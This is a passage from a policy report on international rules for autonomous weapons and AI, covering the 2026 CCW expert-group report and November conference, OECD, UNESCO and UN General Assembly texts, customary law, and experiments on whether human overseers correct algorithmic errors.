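Norway praised the chair's opening line because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan would have preferred obligations but accepted the line, arguing that the text should at least not make the measures optional. The ambiguity helped to produce consensus, but it left open whether a state may deploy the battery if it has no off switch. A state can do so if it regards the list as a set of examples, but not if it regards the list as binding good practice.

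### What the last week removed

Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's description of the weapons, its affirmation of human control and judgement, and its restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law. But it considered the text significantly weaker than the drafts, and named Russia and the United States among the states that had insisted on changes. Its list of losses matches the earlier drafts fairly well:

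- **Design and development.** The December draft applied the law of armed conflict to the development as well as the use of these weapons, and required designers to take the prohibitions and measures into account.
- **Other branches of law.** The December draft required compliance with international law, "in particular" the law of armed conflict.
- **Ethical considerations.** In the December draft, states were to ensure due regard for them within the chain of command. Israel had found it confusing to combine legal and ethical assessment with the chain of command in one paragraph.
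- **Four technical requirements.** In the July draft, weapons had to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

The change concerning other branches of law may matter less than Human Rights Watch suggests. The organization reports that the text now covers only the law of armed conflict, but the chair spoke of the international law that applies in armed conflict, a phrase the United States had proposed. Norway thought this phrase would include human rights law where that applies in wartime. The change excludes uses outside armed conflict, such as policing, but the convention does not cover those anyway.

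The loss of the four technical requirements is probably the most serious. Traceability lets investigators reconstruct why a weapon fired. If the battery had shot down the airliner, they would need to know whether the officer had set the speed too low or the radar had misread it. Without such records it is harder to hold anyone accountable, which the report also demands. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states in August to keep these requirements together with the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. The ban seems to have survived, and it implies some predictability, but not that anyone can explain the weapon's behaviour afterwards.

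The chair deleted another paragraph before the revised draft of 3 September. It would have had states refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that they could not use lawfully. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland and Brazil warned that further dilution would endanger the package, and the four technical requirements appear to have been removed after that warning.

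Other restrictions had been dropped earlier. The December draft would have limited the weapons to military objects, and the ICRC had wanted a narrower limit, to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning but not when it takes children home in the afternoon, and an autonomous weapon may not detect the difference. The ICRC also proposed a ban on weapons triggered by a person's presence, because it could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would reliably spare the wounded and those who surrender. Human Rights Watch also wanted a ban on targeting people, but was willing to leave it to later negotiations.

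Austria told the preparatory talks the following week that the outcome remained well below its expectations. It complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute to a text the group had worked on for three years. But it called the report a solid basis and argued that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining differences. It wanted the November conference to adopt a mandate to negotiate.

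Austria was one of 76 states that Human Rights Watch counted in favour of negotiations. They included 70 of the convention's 128 parties, a majority. A year earlier, 42 states had backed a joint statement to the same effect.

### The November conference

The group's report recommended that the conference endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the work would continue. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding treaty, which they wanted to complete within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian.

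About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters. This figure is not directly comparable with September's 76, since a state can support binding rules without endorsing negotiations on this text. The Guardian attributed the failure to reach agreement to Russian objections that an all-night session could not overcome, while activists blamed both Russia and the United States.

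Russia had argued at the preparatory talks that existing law fully applies and that there is no convincing case for additional preventive restrictions. It said that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war and that states themselves should decide on the forms of human control. It wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion. The United States also holds that existing law is sufficient, ThePrint reported in March. Austria replied that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way, which could weaken the law itself.

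The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. Its mandate gives states two years "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group is to develop the instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

This goes further than the previous mandate, under which the group had to "further consider and formulate" only elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025). The group now has to produce an instrument and can no longer postpone the question of its legal force indefinitely. But it can settle on a political declaration, and any state that opposed a treaty in November can block the group from recommending one in 2028.

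According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's Swiss president said some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". Its replacement, "elaborate", is less of a concession than it sounds, because the UN General Assembly set up a committee in 2019 to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime and had a binding treaty five years later. However, that committee's mandate named a convention, while the new mandate names only an instrument.

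Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026, and regretted that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states implement the convention. The Swiss president also called the result a significant achievement. He expected the next two years to clarify which weapons the law of armed conflict prohibits and which ones states can regulate, the same distinction as in the two-tier approach.

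The ICRC regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It again asked for bans on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people. It also reminded governments that, in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots spoke of a "watered-down mandate", according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states would only talk for a fourteenth year while the weapons were already in use. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose country had co-sponsored the failed proposal, conceded that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

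The title of Stanciuc (2026), *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, restates the argument of the 2019 principles. No delegation in Geneva disputed that argument, so it could not resolve whether there should be a treaty. Russia and Austria both accept that people answer for what an autonomous weapon does, but they disagree about whether new law should prescribe how much control those people must have. The group has to settle that question by 2028.

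## The OECD, UNESCO and the UN General Assembly

The expert group in Geneva deals only with weapons, and about a third of the world's states have not joined the convention under which it meets. The OECD's principles on AI, UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and several resolutions of the UN General Assembly also address human agency and have a much wider reach. None of these texts creates legal duties by itself, but unwritten customary law also binds states, and the agreement among these texts might have produced a binding rule of that kind.

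### The OECD's change of wording

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD's council adopted it in May 2019 and revised it in November 2023 and May 2024. It contains principles for "AI actors", the organisations and individuals that play an active part in an AI system's life cycle, for instance by building or operating it.

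In its 2019 principle on human rights and democratic values, the OECD asked AI actors to provide safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". The 2024 revision replaced this wording with "capacity for human agency and oversight" and extended the safeguards to misuse and unintended uses.

The old phrase, "human determination", was arguably stronger on who decides. If a bank must leave room for it, somebody there should be able to decide the application of the woman who scored 37, whereas the bank can exercise oversight merely by having an analyst watch the national refusal rate. The OECD's list of reasons for the revision does not explain the change, and the drafters may only have wanted to match the vocabulary of the EU's guidelines and the AI Act. Both versions introduce human involvement with "such as", which makes it one example of a safeguard, and the safeguards need only suit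 the context.

The revision also added a call for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD writes in its introduction to the text that this should happen "by human interaction", but the principle itself does not include those words, so an automatic cut-off would satisfy it.

The OECD holds AI actors accountable for the proper functioning of their systems, and a machine cannot be an AI actor. Its definition of an AI system is harder to reconcile with the idea that people decide, because it lists decisions among the outputs a system can generate, along with predictions and recommendations. The 2019 version did tie the system to "human-defined objectives", but the OECD dropped that phrase in 2023 to clarify that objectives may be implicit.

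Eight states outside the OECD's 38 members had adhered to the principles by December 2023, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore (OECD, 2024). In May 2024 the OECD announced 47 adherents, now including the EU. In June 2019 the G20, whose members include China, India and Russia, had welcomed principles drawn from the 2019 text, though with the old wording on human determination.

Adherents make a political commitment to do their best. The report to ministers found that 41 of the 46 adherents had a national AI strategy. A strategy shows that a government takes AI policy seriously, but it does not guarantee that any clerk can overrule an algorithm's score.

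### UNESCO on life and death

UNESCO's member states, 193 by its own count, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The United States, which had left UNESCO in 2018, was not among them. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

UNESCO's (2021) recommendation is more specific than the OECD's about responsibility. It says governments should ensure that it is always possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system "to physical persons or to existing legal entities". Existing legal entities include banks, but not the kind of electronic person that the European Parliament once considered. The recommendation also advises governments not to give AI systems legal personality.

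According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, liability can always be attributed "to humans". This is narrower than the original text, under which it is enough for the bank to be liable for a refusal, even if nobody can name the employee who caused it.

UNESCO's members were more permissive about decisions. They accepted that people may rely on AI because it works well, and may cede control to it in limited contexts, as long as people choose to do so and keep the ultimate responsibility. A person therefore stays in command but need not take part in each decision. The members also wrote that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." In a separate paragraph, they called for final human determination where a decision may be hard to reverse or may involve life and death.

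An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and shocks the heart within seconds, without human approval. Whether or not its software counts as AI, nobody would want a doctor to approve each shock. The words "as a rule" in UNESCO's recommendation leave room for such a device. The passage on health care leaves less room, because UNESCO's members want humans always to take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. The best answer is probably that the doctor and the patient took that decision when they chose the implant. This reading is sensible, but it closely resembles the argument that a commander decides on a strike when she launches a weapon that will find its target an hour later.

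### The General Assembly's resolutions

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that the United States had proposed. The resolution covers only civilian uses. It encourages states to promote human oversight, for example through review of automated decisions or, where appropriate, a human alternative. This is probably the closest that all UN members have come to the idea behind Article 22 of the GDPR, though the resolution only encourages these measures.

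The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on a draft resolution on autonomous weapons every autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes on it in December.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (December 2023) | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 79/62 (December 2024) | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
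| 80/57 (December 2025) | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Committee vote (October 2026) | 163 | – | – | – |

The 2024 figures come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), and those for 2025 from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The last row is incomplete because the ICRC's statement, as Anews quotes it, includes only the number in favour.

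The 2026 figure is best compared with earlier committee votes, since more delegations usually take part in December. The committee approved the first resolution in 2023 with 164 votes, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. Support was 161 states in 2024 and 156 in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Support in 2026 was therefore about as high as in 2023, although governments were now asking for much more.

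In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views, including on "the role of humans in the use of force". United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reports that Egypt's delegate wanted more and said an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people. In 2024 the Assembly set up consultations in New York, open to all states. In 2025 it called on the parties to the weapons convention to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The ICRC describes the 2026 text as a call to negotiate an instrument, which the parties did not act on at their conference the next month.

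The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the text of resolution 80/57, contains one sentence on people, in which the Assembly stresses "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force" to ensure responsibility, accountability and states' compliance with international law. "Role" is a weaker term than "control" or "judgement", since even the engineer who designs a weapon has a role. The sentence is also in the preamble, where the Assembly explains its motives, rather than among its requests.

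Delegations can ask for separate votes on paragraphs they dislike. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists eleven such votes on this resolution in December 2025, but none on the sentence about humans. Either no state disagreed with that sentence or none thought it strong enough to oppose. The call to complete the elements was more controversial, with 138 states voting for it, 5 against and 14 abstaining.

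### Military AI and nuclear command

The Assembly also votes on military AI more broadly, including software that suggests targets or plans supplies. Its December 2024 resolution, which led to the ICRC's submission, affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of such systems. A year later the Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold informal exchanges in Geneva. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. These resolutions give governments an occasion to discuss human control but do not require them to keep it.

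The strongest wording appears in a 2025 resolution on nuclear weapons. In its first paragraph, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Assembly "demands" that human control and oversight "is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until states have eliminated the weapons. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the resolution was the Assembly's first attempt to address the risk that corrupted data leads to a hasty or mistaken launch.

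The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: France, Israel (which has never confirmed its arsenal), North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other opponents were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

In 2022 the British, French and American governments had jointly declared that they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. They may have opposed the Assembly's demand because it is broader, covering whole systems, including radar and radio links. They may also have objected to the Assembly making demands about their arsenals at all.

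### When agreement becomes law

In general, only Security Council resolutions bind states, as Computer Weekly points out, but General Assembly resolutions can help create customary law.

A rule of customary international law exists when states generally behave in a certain way and do so because they believe the law requires or permits it. For example, governments don't arrest visiting foreign ministers because they believe the law forbids it, and that practice is law. They also send condolences when a foreign president dies, but they do this only out of courtesy, so no legal rule requires it.

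In 2018 the International Law Commission, a body of 34 lawyers elected by the General Assembly, adopted 16 conclusions on how to identify rules of customary international law. State practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be unanimous or last for any particular time. A state that openly objects while a rule is forming, and keeps objecting, is not bound by it.

Under one conclusion, a resolution of an international organisation cannot create a customary rule by itself, but it can be evidence that a rule exists or help one to develop. A provision in a resolution reflects customary law only if states follow it in practice and accept it as law. In its commentary, the commission advises lawyers to look closely at the wording, the size of the majority and the reasons states gave for their votes.

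The International Court of Justice has reached different conclusions on whether General Assembly resolutions show that a rule is customary law. In 1986 it treated a declaration that the Assembly had adopted without a vote as evidence that states accepted the ban on the use of force as law. In 1996 it found that a series of Assembly resolutions declaring the use of nuclear weapons illegal did not prove a customary ban, because many states had voted against them or abstained.

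So 163 votes do not settle the matter. The principle also contains three separate claims, about machines, accountability and decisions, and the evidence for each is different.

### Do states accept that machines have no duties?

No state treats a computer program as having obligations under international law, and UNESCO's members advised against giving AI systems legal personality. Commercial law takes the same approach. A 2005 UN convention allows contracts made by automated systems interacting with each other, and under its official explanatory note, the person or company on whose behalf a machine was programmed is responsible for the machine's messages.

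The claim is therefore correct as a description of present law, whether or not a customary rule supports it. A machine would have legal duties only if a rule imposed them, and no international rule does.

It is much harder to show that international law forbids states from changing this. France tried a similar argument in 1927, in a dispute with Turkey over a collision at sea. It argued that states rarely prosecuted foreign sailors for collisions on the high seas, so they must have a duty not to. The world court of the time replied that this proved a custom only if states had held back because they felt obliged to. Most governments have probably never considered whether they could make a robot liable.

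The few governments that came close met no objection of this kind. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia. This was mainly publicity, but no government is known to have protested that it broke international law. A government that wanted to create electronic persons with their own insurance fund would have to defend the idea on its merits, but customary international law would probably not prevent it.

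### Do people have to remain answerable?

This claim is the best supported, because much of it was law before anyone built an autonomous weapon. Under the customary rules on state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its army does, whether a soldier uses a rifle or a program. Individuals who commit war crimes are also criminally responsible under customary law.

The General Assembly's resolutions are good evidence that states believe international law makes no exception for autonomous weapons. In December 2025, 147 states voted for the paragraph affirming that international law applies to these weapons, none voted against and 9 abstained. Russia, Israel and the United States voted against the resolution as a whole, but not against this paragraph.

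The customary rules make the state pay compensation for an unlawful strike. Despite the slogan that a human must always answer, there can still be a responsibility gap, in which no individual deserves punishment.

Customary international law also offers little guidance on the refused loan. National laws differ on whether the bank or the credit agency pays for a wrong score, and on whether the woman must prove that someone was at fault. The Council of Europe's treaty does not impose one answer even on its own parties. UNESCO's members agreed that it "should" always be possible to attribute responsibility, but left the details to each government. For private decisions, this remains a recommendation, which national law usually but not always satisfies.

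### Does a person have to decide?

The claim that a person must make the decision is the weakest of the three in customary law, though it gets the most attention.

Civilian practice is widespread but inconsistent. China passed a data protection law in 2021 that lets people refuse solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Brazil's 2018 law gave people a right to have a natural person review such decisions, but the government removed the reference to a natural person before the law took effect. In 2025 the United Kingdom, which had inherited Article 22 of the GDPR, passed a law that permits most solely automated decisions if companies provide safeguards. None of these governments claimed that international law required its choice. Other states could have objected to the British change if custom required a human decision, but apparently none did.

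Those who see a customary rule on weapons emerging can cite the General Assembly votes, UNESCO's sentence on life and death decisions, and the expert group's September 2026 report, which requires "control and human judgement". Hardly any government publicly argues that machines should decide whom to kill.

Their opponents can point to military practice. Warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles since about 1980, and other states have not treated this as illegal. According to the commission's conclusions, states' failure to react to a practice can be evidence that they accept it as lawful, if the circumstances called for a reaction. One could reply that crews supervise these guns, which fire at missiles and not at people. But then the practice supports only a rule that people set the limits within which a weapon fires, which few states have ever disputed.

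The states that make many of these weapons also object. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that Russia, Israel and the United States opposed new rules at the November conference. The International Court of Justice held in 1969 that the practice of specially affected states matters when a rule is forming. The doctrine is contested, partly because countries where others test such weapons are surely affected as well. Even without it, a new rule would hardly bind these three states as long as they keep objecting. Türkiye's declaration on the September text seems to have been meant as the same kind of objection.

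The Assembly's call for negotiations also weakens the case that international law already requires a human decision. States would have less need of a treaty if they already considered a human decision compulsory. This is not conclusive, because treaties sometimes confirm existing law. In 1946 the Assembly affirmed that genocide was a crime under international law, and two years later states confirmed this in a convention. But the Assembly had declared that law plainly before the treaty, while in 2025 it only stressed the importance of a human role.

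Some campaigners therefore rely on the Martens clause, which dates from 1899 and also appears in the preamble of the weapons convention. Under the clause, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no treaty applies. A vote by 163 governments is at least some evidence of public conscience. But lawyers disagree on whether the clause can make a weapon illegal by itself or only guides the interpretation of other rules. The International Court of Justice cited it in its 1996 opinion but did not find that nuclear weapons were illegal in all circumstances.

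State practice on the decision to launch nuclear weapons may be close to uniform. The British, French and American declaration supports this, and in November 2024 the presidents of China and the United States agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed government openly claims the right to let software decide on a launch, but six of them voted against the resolution that demands human control. A government that keeps people in charge as a matter of policy but refuses to call it a duty can change the policy without breaking customary law.

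## Whether people in fact correct algorithms

International texts on algorithms mostly assume that a person overseeing a system will notice its mistakes and correct them. Researchers have tested this on recruiters, lenders, doctors, officials and future army officers, with mixed and often discouraging results. People miss many of a system's errors. They also overrule it when it is right, which the official texts hardly discuss.

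### Recruiters and lenders

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service, ran one of the larger experiments. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) tested whether professionals would stop software from discriminating by gender or nationality.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. As a stand-in for work, each added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and could repay as much or as little as they liked. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version ignored both.

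In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from the fair software and 477 saw grades from the generic software. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and lenders earned more if the borrower had repaid more. The researchers warned users of the generic software that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

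The warning had no measurable effect. Participants followed the generic software as often as the fair one and rated the two as equally fair. They followed neither very often. Even when the software strongly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

The generic software still shifted choices against Italians. Its effect on women is less clear. The detailed analysis finds that it introduced a bias against women only among male participants, though the report's summary leaves out this qualification. Participants who decided alone had slightly favoured women, and overall the generic software mainly reduced that preference. German participants who used the fair software remained biased against Italians.

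Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, that they saw algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Of the two, Article 14 of the AI Act mentions only automation bias, so a provider could comply with the article without addressing overseers who override good advice to suit their own prejudices.

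Overriding the software also cost participants money. Lenders without software got back 109 units on average and those with the generic version 110, but always following the generic version would have got them 120. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers did not test the software on people outside the group they had trained it on. The fair version would have earned lenders only 115, so a lender who cared only about repayments had a reason to prefer the generic version, which discriminated.

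Real employers can create the same incentive. In longer interviews afterwards, thirteen participants described their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. If a bank profits from its software's discrimination, the bank's own staff may be the wrong people to rely on to correct it.

A newer American experiment found much stronger deference. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that University of Washington researchers asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 jobs with simulated AI recommendations, some of them racially biased. Without biased advice, participants chose candidates of different races about equally often. When the advice favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 percent of cases, according to the researchers' October 2025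 paper.

The difference probably comes from the tasks. The American applicants were equally qualified, so participants had little reason to disagree with the recommendation. The European professionals could see differences in education, income and interview scores, and had opinions about all of them. This is a problem for oversight, because software bias matters most among applicants who are otherwise hard to tell apart.

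### Officials

Good evidence on public officials is scarcer, partly because authorities rarely know which of their decisions were wrong. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes several well-documented cases.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. According to Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, advisers changed fewer than one result in 100.

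In Australia, the Robodebt scheme of 2016 to 2019 compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and demanded money back when the two did not match. Staff were supposed to check the debt notices, but many approved them without a proper review because managers set targets for the number of notices. These officials had the power to intervene, but their employer did not want them to use it.

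Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. An external audit found that officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. This rate alone does not show how well officers correct the system's errors. If the system is right 95 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer would follow it just as often. An auditor would also need to know whether the few results that officers changed were the wrong ones.

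Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses software to score calls about suspected child abuse, and for a time a technical fault caused it to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) compared the staff's decisions with the scores the software should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override some recommendations. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they did not depend on the score alone.

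Experiments with officials also suggest that people do not simply obey machines. In three experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) did not find that people follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. The last experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, took place shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that had helped to wrongly accuse parents of benefit fraud, which may have made the civil servants more cautious. Gaudeul and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which police officers followed AI advice when it matched their professional intuition. Such officers will correct the AI only when they disagree with it, so they will miss any mistake they share with it.

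### People and software together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis from MIT, pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The combination fell furthest short in tasks that involved making a decision.

In one of the pooled experiments, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55 percent of the time alone, the software 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent, because people sometimes overruled the software when it was right. In another, people classified photographs of birds. They were right 81 percent of the time alone, the software 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. People who were better than the software at a task also seemed to be better at judging when to trust it.

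This is a problem for the claim that a person should make the decision. The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since then. If the pattern holds, human reviewers will become more likely to make a system's results worse as the system improves. A court or welfare office may still want a person for other reasons, such as hearing an applicant's side, but it could not justify having one on accuracy alone.

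In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists got about 80 percent right when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Even they probably did much worse with wrong suggestions than they would have done without any advice.

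A trial with a modern language model found a smaller effect in the same direction. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from ChatGPT on six written cases. They planted errors in three of the six answers given to half of the doctors. Those doctors scored about 73 percent and the others about 85, although all had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. The trial was small, and written cases leave out much of what a doctor learns from seeing a patient.

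### Cadets and targets

There is little research on whether soldiers correct algorithms, although the stakes are higher for armies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each participant identified a target in a fictional military scenario, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Comparing the two answers showed whether a participant gave in to bad advice or ignored good advice.

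The cadets were less prone to both errors than the public. The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but say they cannot prove it. The comparison supports only a cautious reading, because cadets are not yet officers and these cadets were not in combat when they took the survey, which they did in a median of 12 minutes for a very small course bonus. People who choose a military academy may also have differed from the public before they arrived.

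The public sample came from an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults, which the same two lead researchers described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). People who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust the algorithm, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. The effect levelled off among those who knew most. If that is right, brief training might make an operator more likely to rely too much on the algorithm.

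People can cause deaths by overruling a machine as well as by obeying it. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Delegations in the Geneva debate on air defence discussed how an officer could stop a battery that was about to shoot down an airliner, whereas on the Vincennes the crew made the error.

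Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of earlier research that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. They add that AI errors today often look plausible. Both points suggest that current systems are harder to oversee than the simple models in most of these experiments, although few studies have tested this directly.

### A thousand files

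Suppose a bank's software processes 1,000 loan applications and gets 5 percent of them, or 50, wrong. A clerk who spends six minutes on each file and catches 40 percent of the errors corrects 20 decisions and misses 30. The work takes 100 hours, or five hours for each error corrected.

If he has to get through forty files an hour, he finishes in 25 hours but may catch only 10 percent of the wrong decisions, in which case 45 pass. These percentages are invented but not implausible given the experiments above.

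The calculation assumes that the clerk never changes a correct result, but the experiments suggest that he will. If he wrongly overturns 2 percent of the 950 correct decisions, he creates 19 new errors, which offset almost all of his improvement.

| Review | Hours | Errors corrected | New errors | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Every file, 90 seconds each | 25 | 5 | 0 | 45 |
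| Every file, 6 minutes each | 100 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| The same, with 2 percent of correct results overturned | 100 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| Only the 200 least certain files, 6 minutes each | 20 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

The last row assumes that the software's certainty estimates are reliable enough for the 200 files with the lowest certainty to contain half of the errors. The clerk then needs two hours per correction instead of five. But the other 800 applicants get no human review, which conflicts with the idea that a person should make each decision. A bank could also remove 20 errors without any review by a clerk, by improving the software until it is wrong in 3 percent of cases.

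The example also shows why attention fades. The clerk sees 19 correct results for every wrong one, so he would be right 95 percent of the time if he approved everything. If the software improved to one error in 200, he could work for hours without seeing a mistake.

### The case against oversight policies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made the best-known argument against relying on human oversight in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 documents from around the world, including 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten texts on two controversial kinds of risk assessment in the United States. Some restricted only fully automated decisions, as the GDPR does, while others emphasised officials' discretion or demanded meaningful human involvement.

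Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. Second, as a result, an authority can introduce faulty or unjust software, point to the official who checks its results, and avoid harder questions about whether it should use the software at all. The public gets a false sense of security, and the authority and the vendor can blame the official if something goes wrong.

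He finds it striking that governments often defend algorithms as evidence-based while requiring a safeguard for which they cite hardly any evidence. The EU's rule against token human involvement does not fully meet his objection, because a conscientious clerk with full authority may still miss 30 of 50 errors.

Green's reading of the evidence may be a little too pessimistic. The staff in Pennsylvania did recognise wrong scores, and people did improve the results in the bird experiment. His second point still holds, because an authority can use even oversight that sometimes works to justify software that it should have tested first.

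Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls the human operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early accounts blamed the operators even though the control panel had misled them about an open valve.

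A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how hard it is to judge who is to blame when a person fails to correct an algorithm. An Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. Investigators also criticised Uber for a design that did not ensure the driver paid attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was clearly at fault, but Uber had given her the dull job of watching a car that almost always drove correctly, and could have foreseen that someone doing that job would look away.

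The underlying problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, is that companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. The EDPS quotes her conclusion that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". Elish adds that jumping into an emergency at the last minute is "something humans do not do well".

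This matters for texts that require a person to remain accountable. The weapons expert group's principle that accountability cannot pass to machines is meant to stop commanders and governments from blaming software. Without rules on the time, information and authority that operators must have, it could still let commanders and governments blame a subordinate.

### Making oversight work

Few of the critics want to remove people from the process. Green rejects both fully automated government and a general ban on algorithms. Other researchers and regulators have proposed ways to give overseers a realistic chance of correcting algorithms. The most detailed official list is the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions to assess themselves, not as a compliance test, and warns in it that oversight is no "silver bullet".

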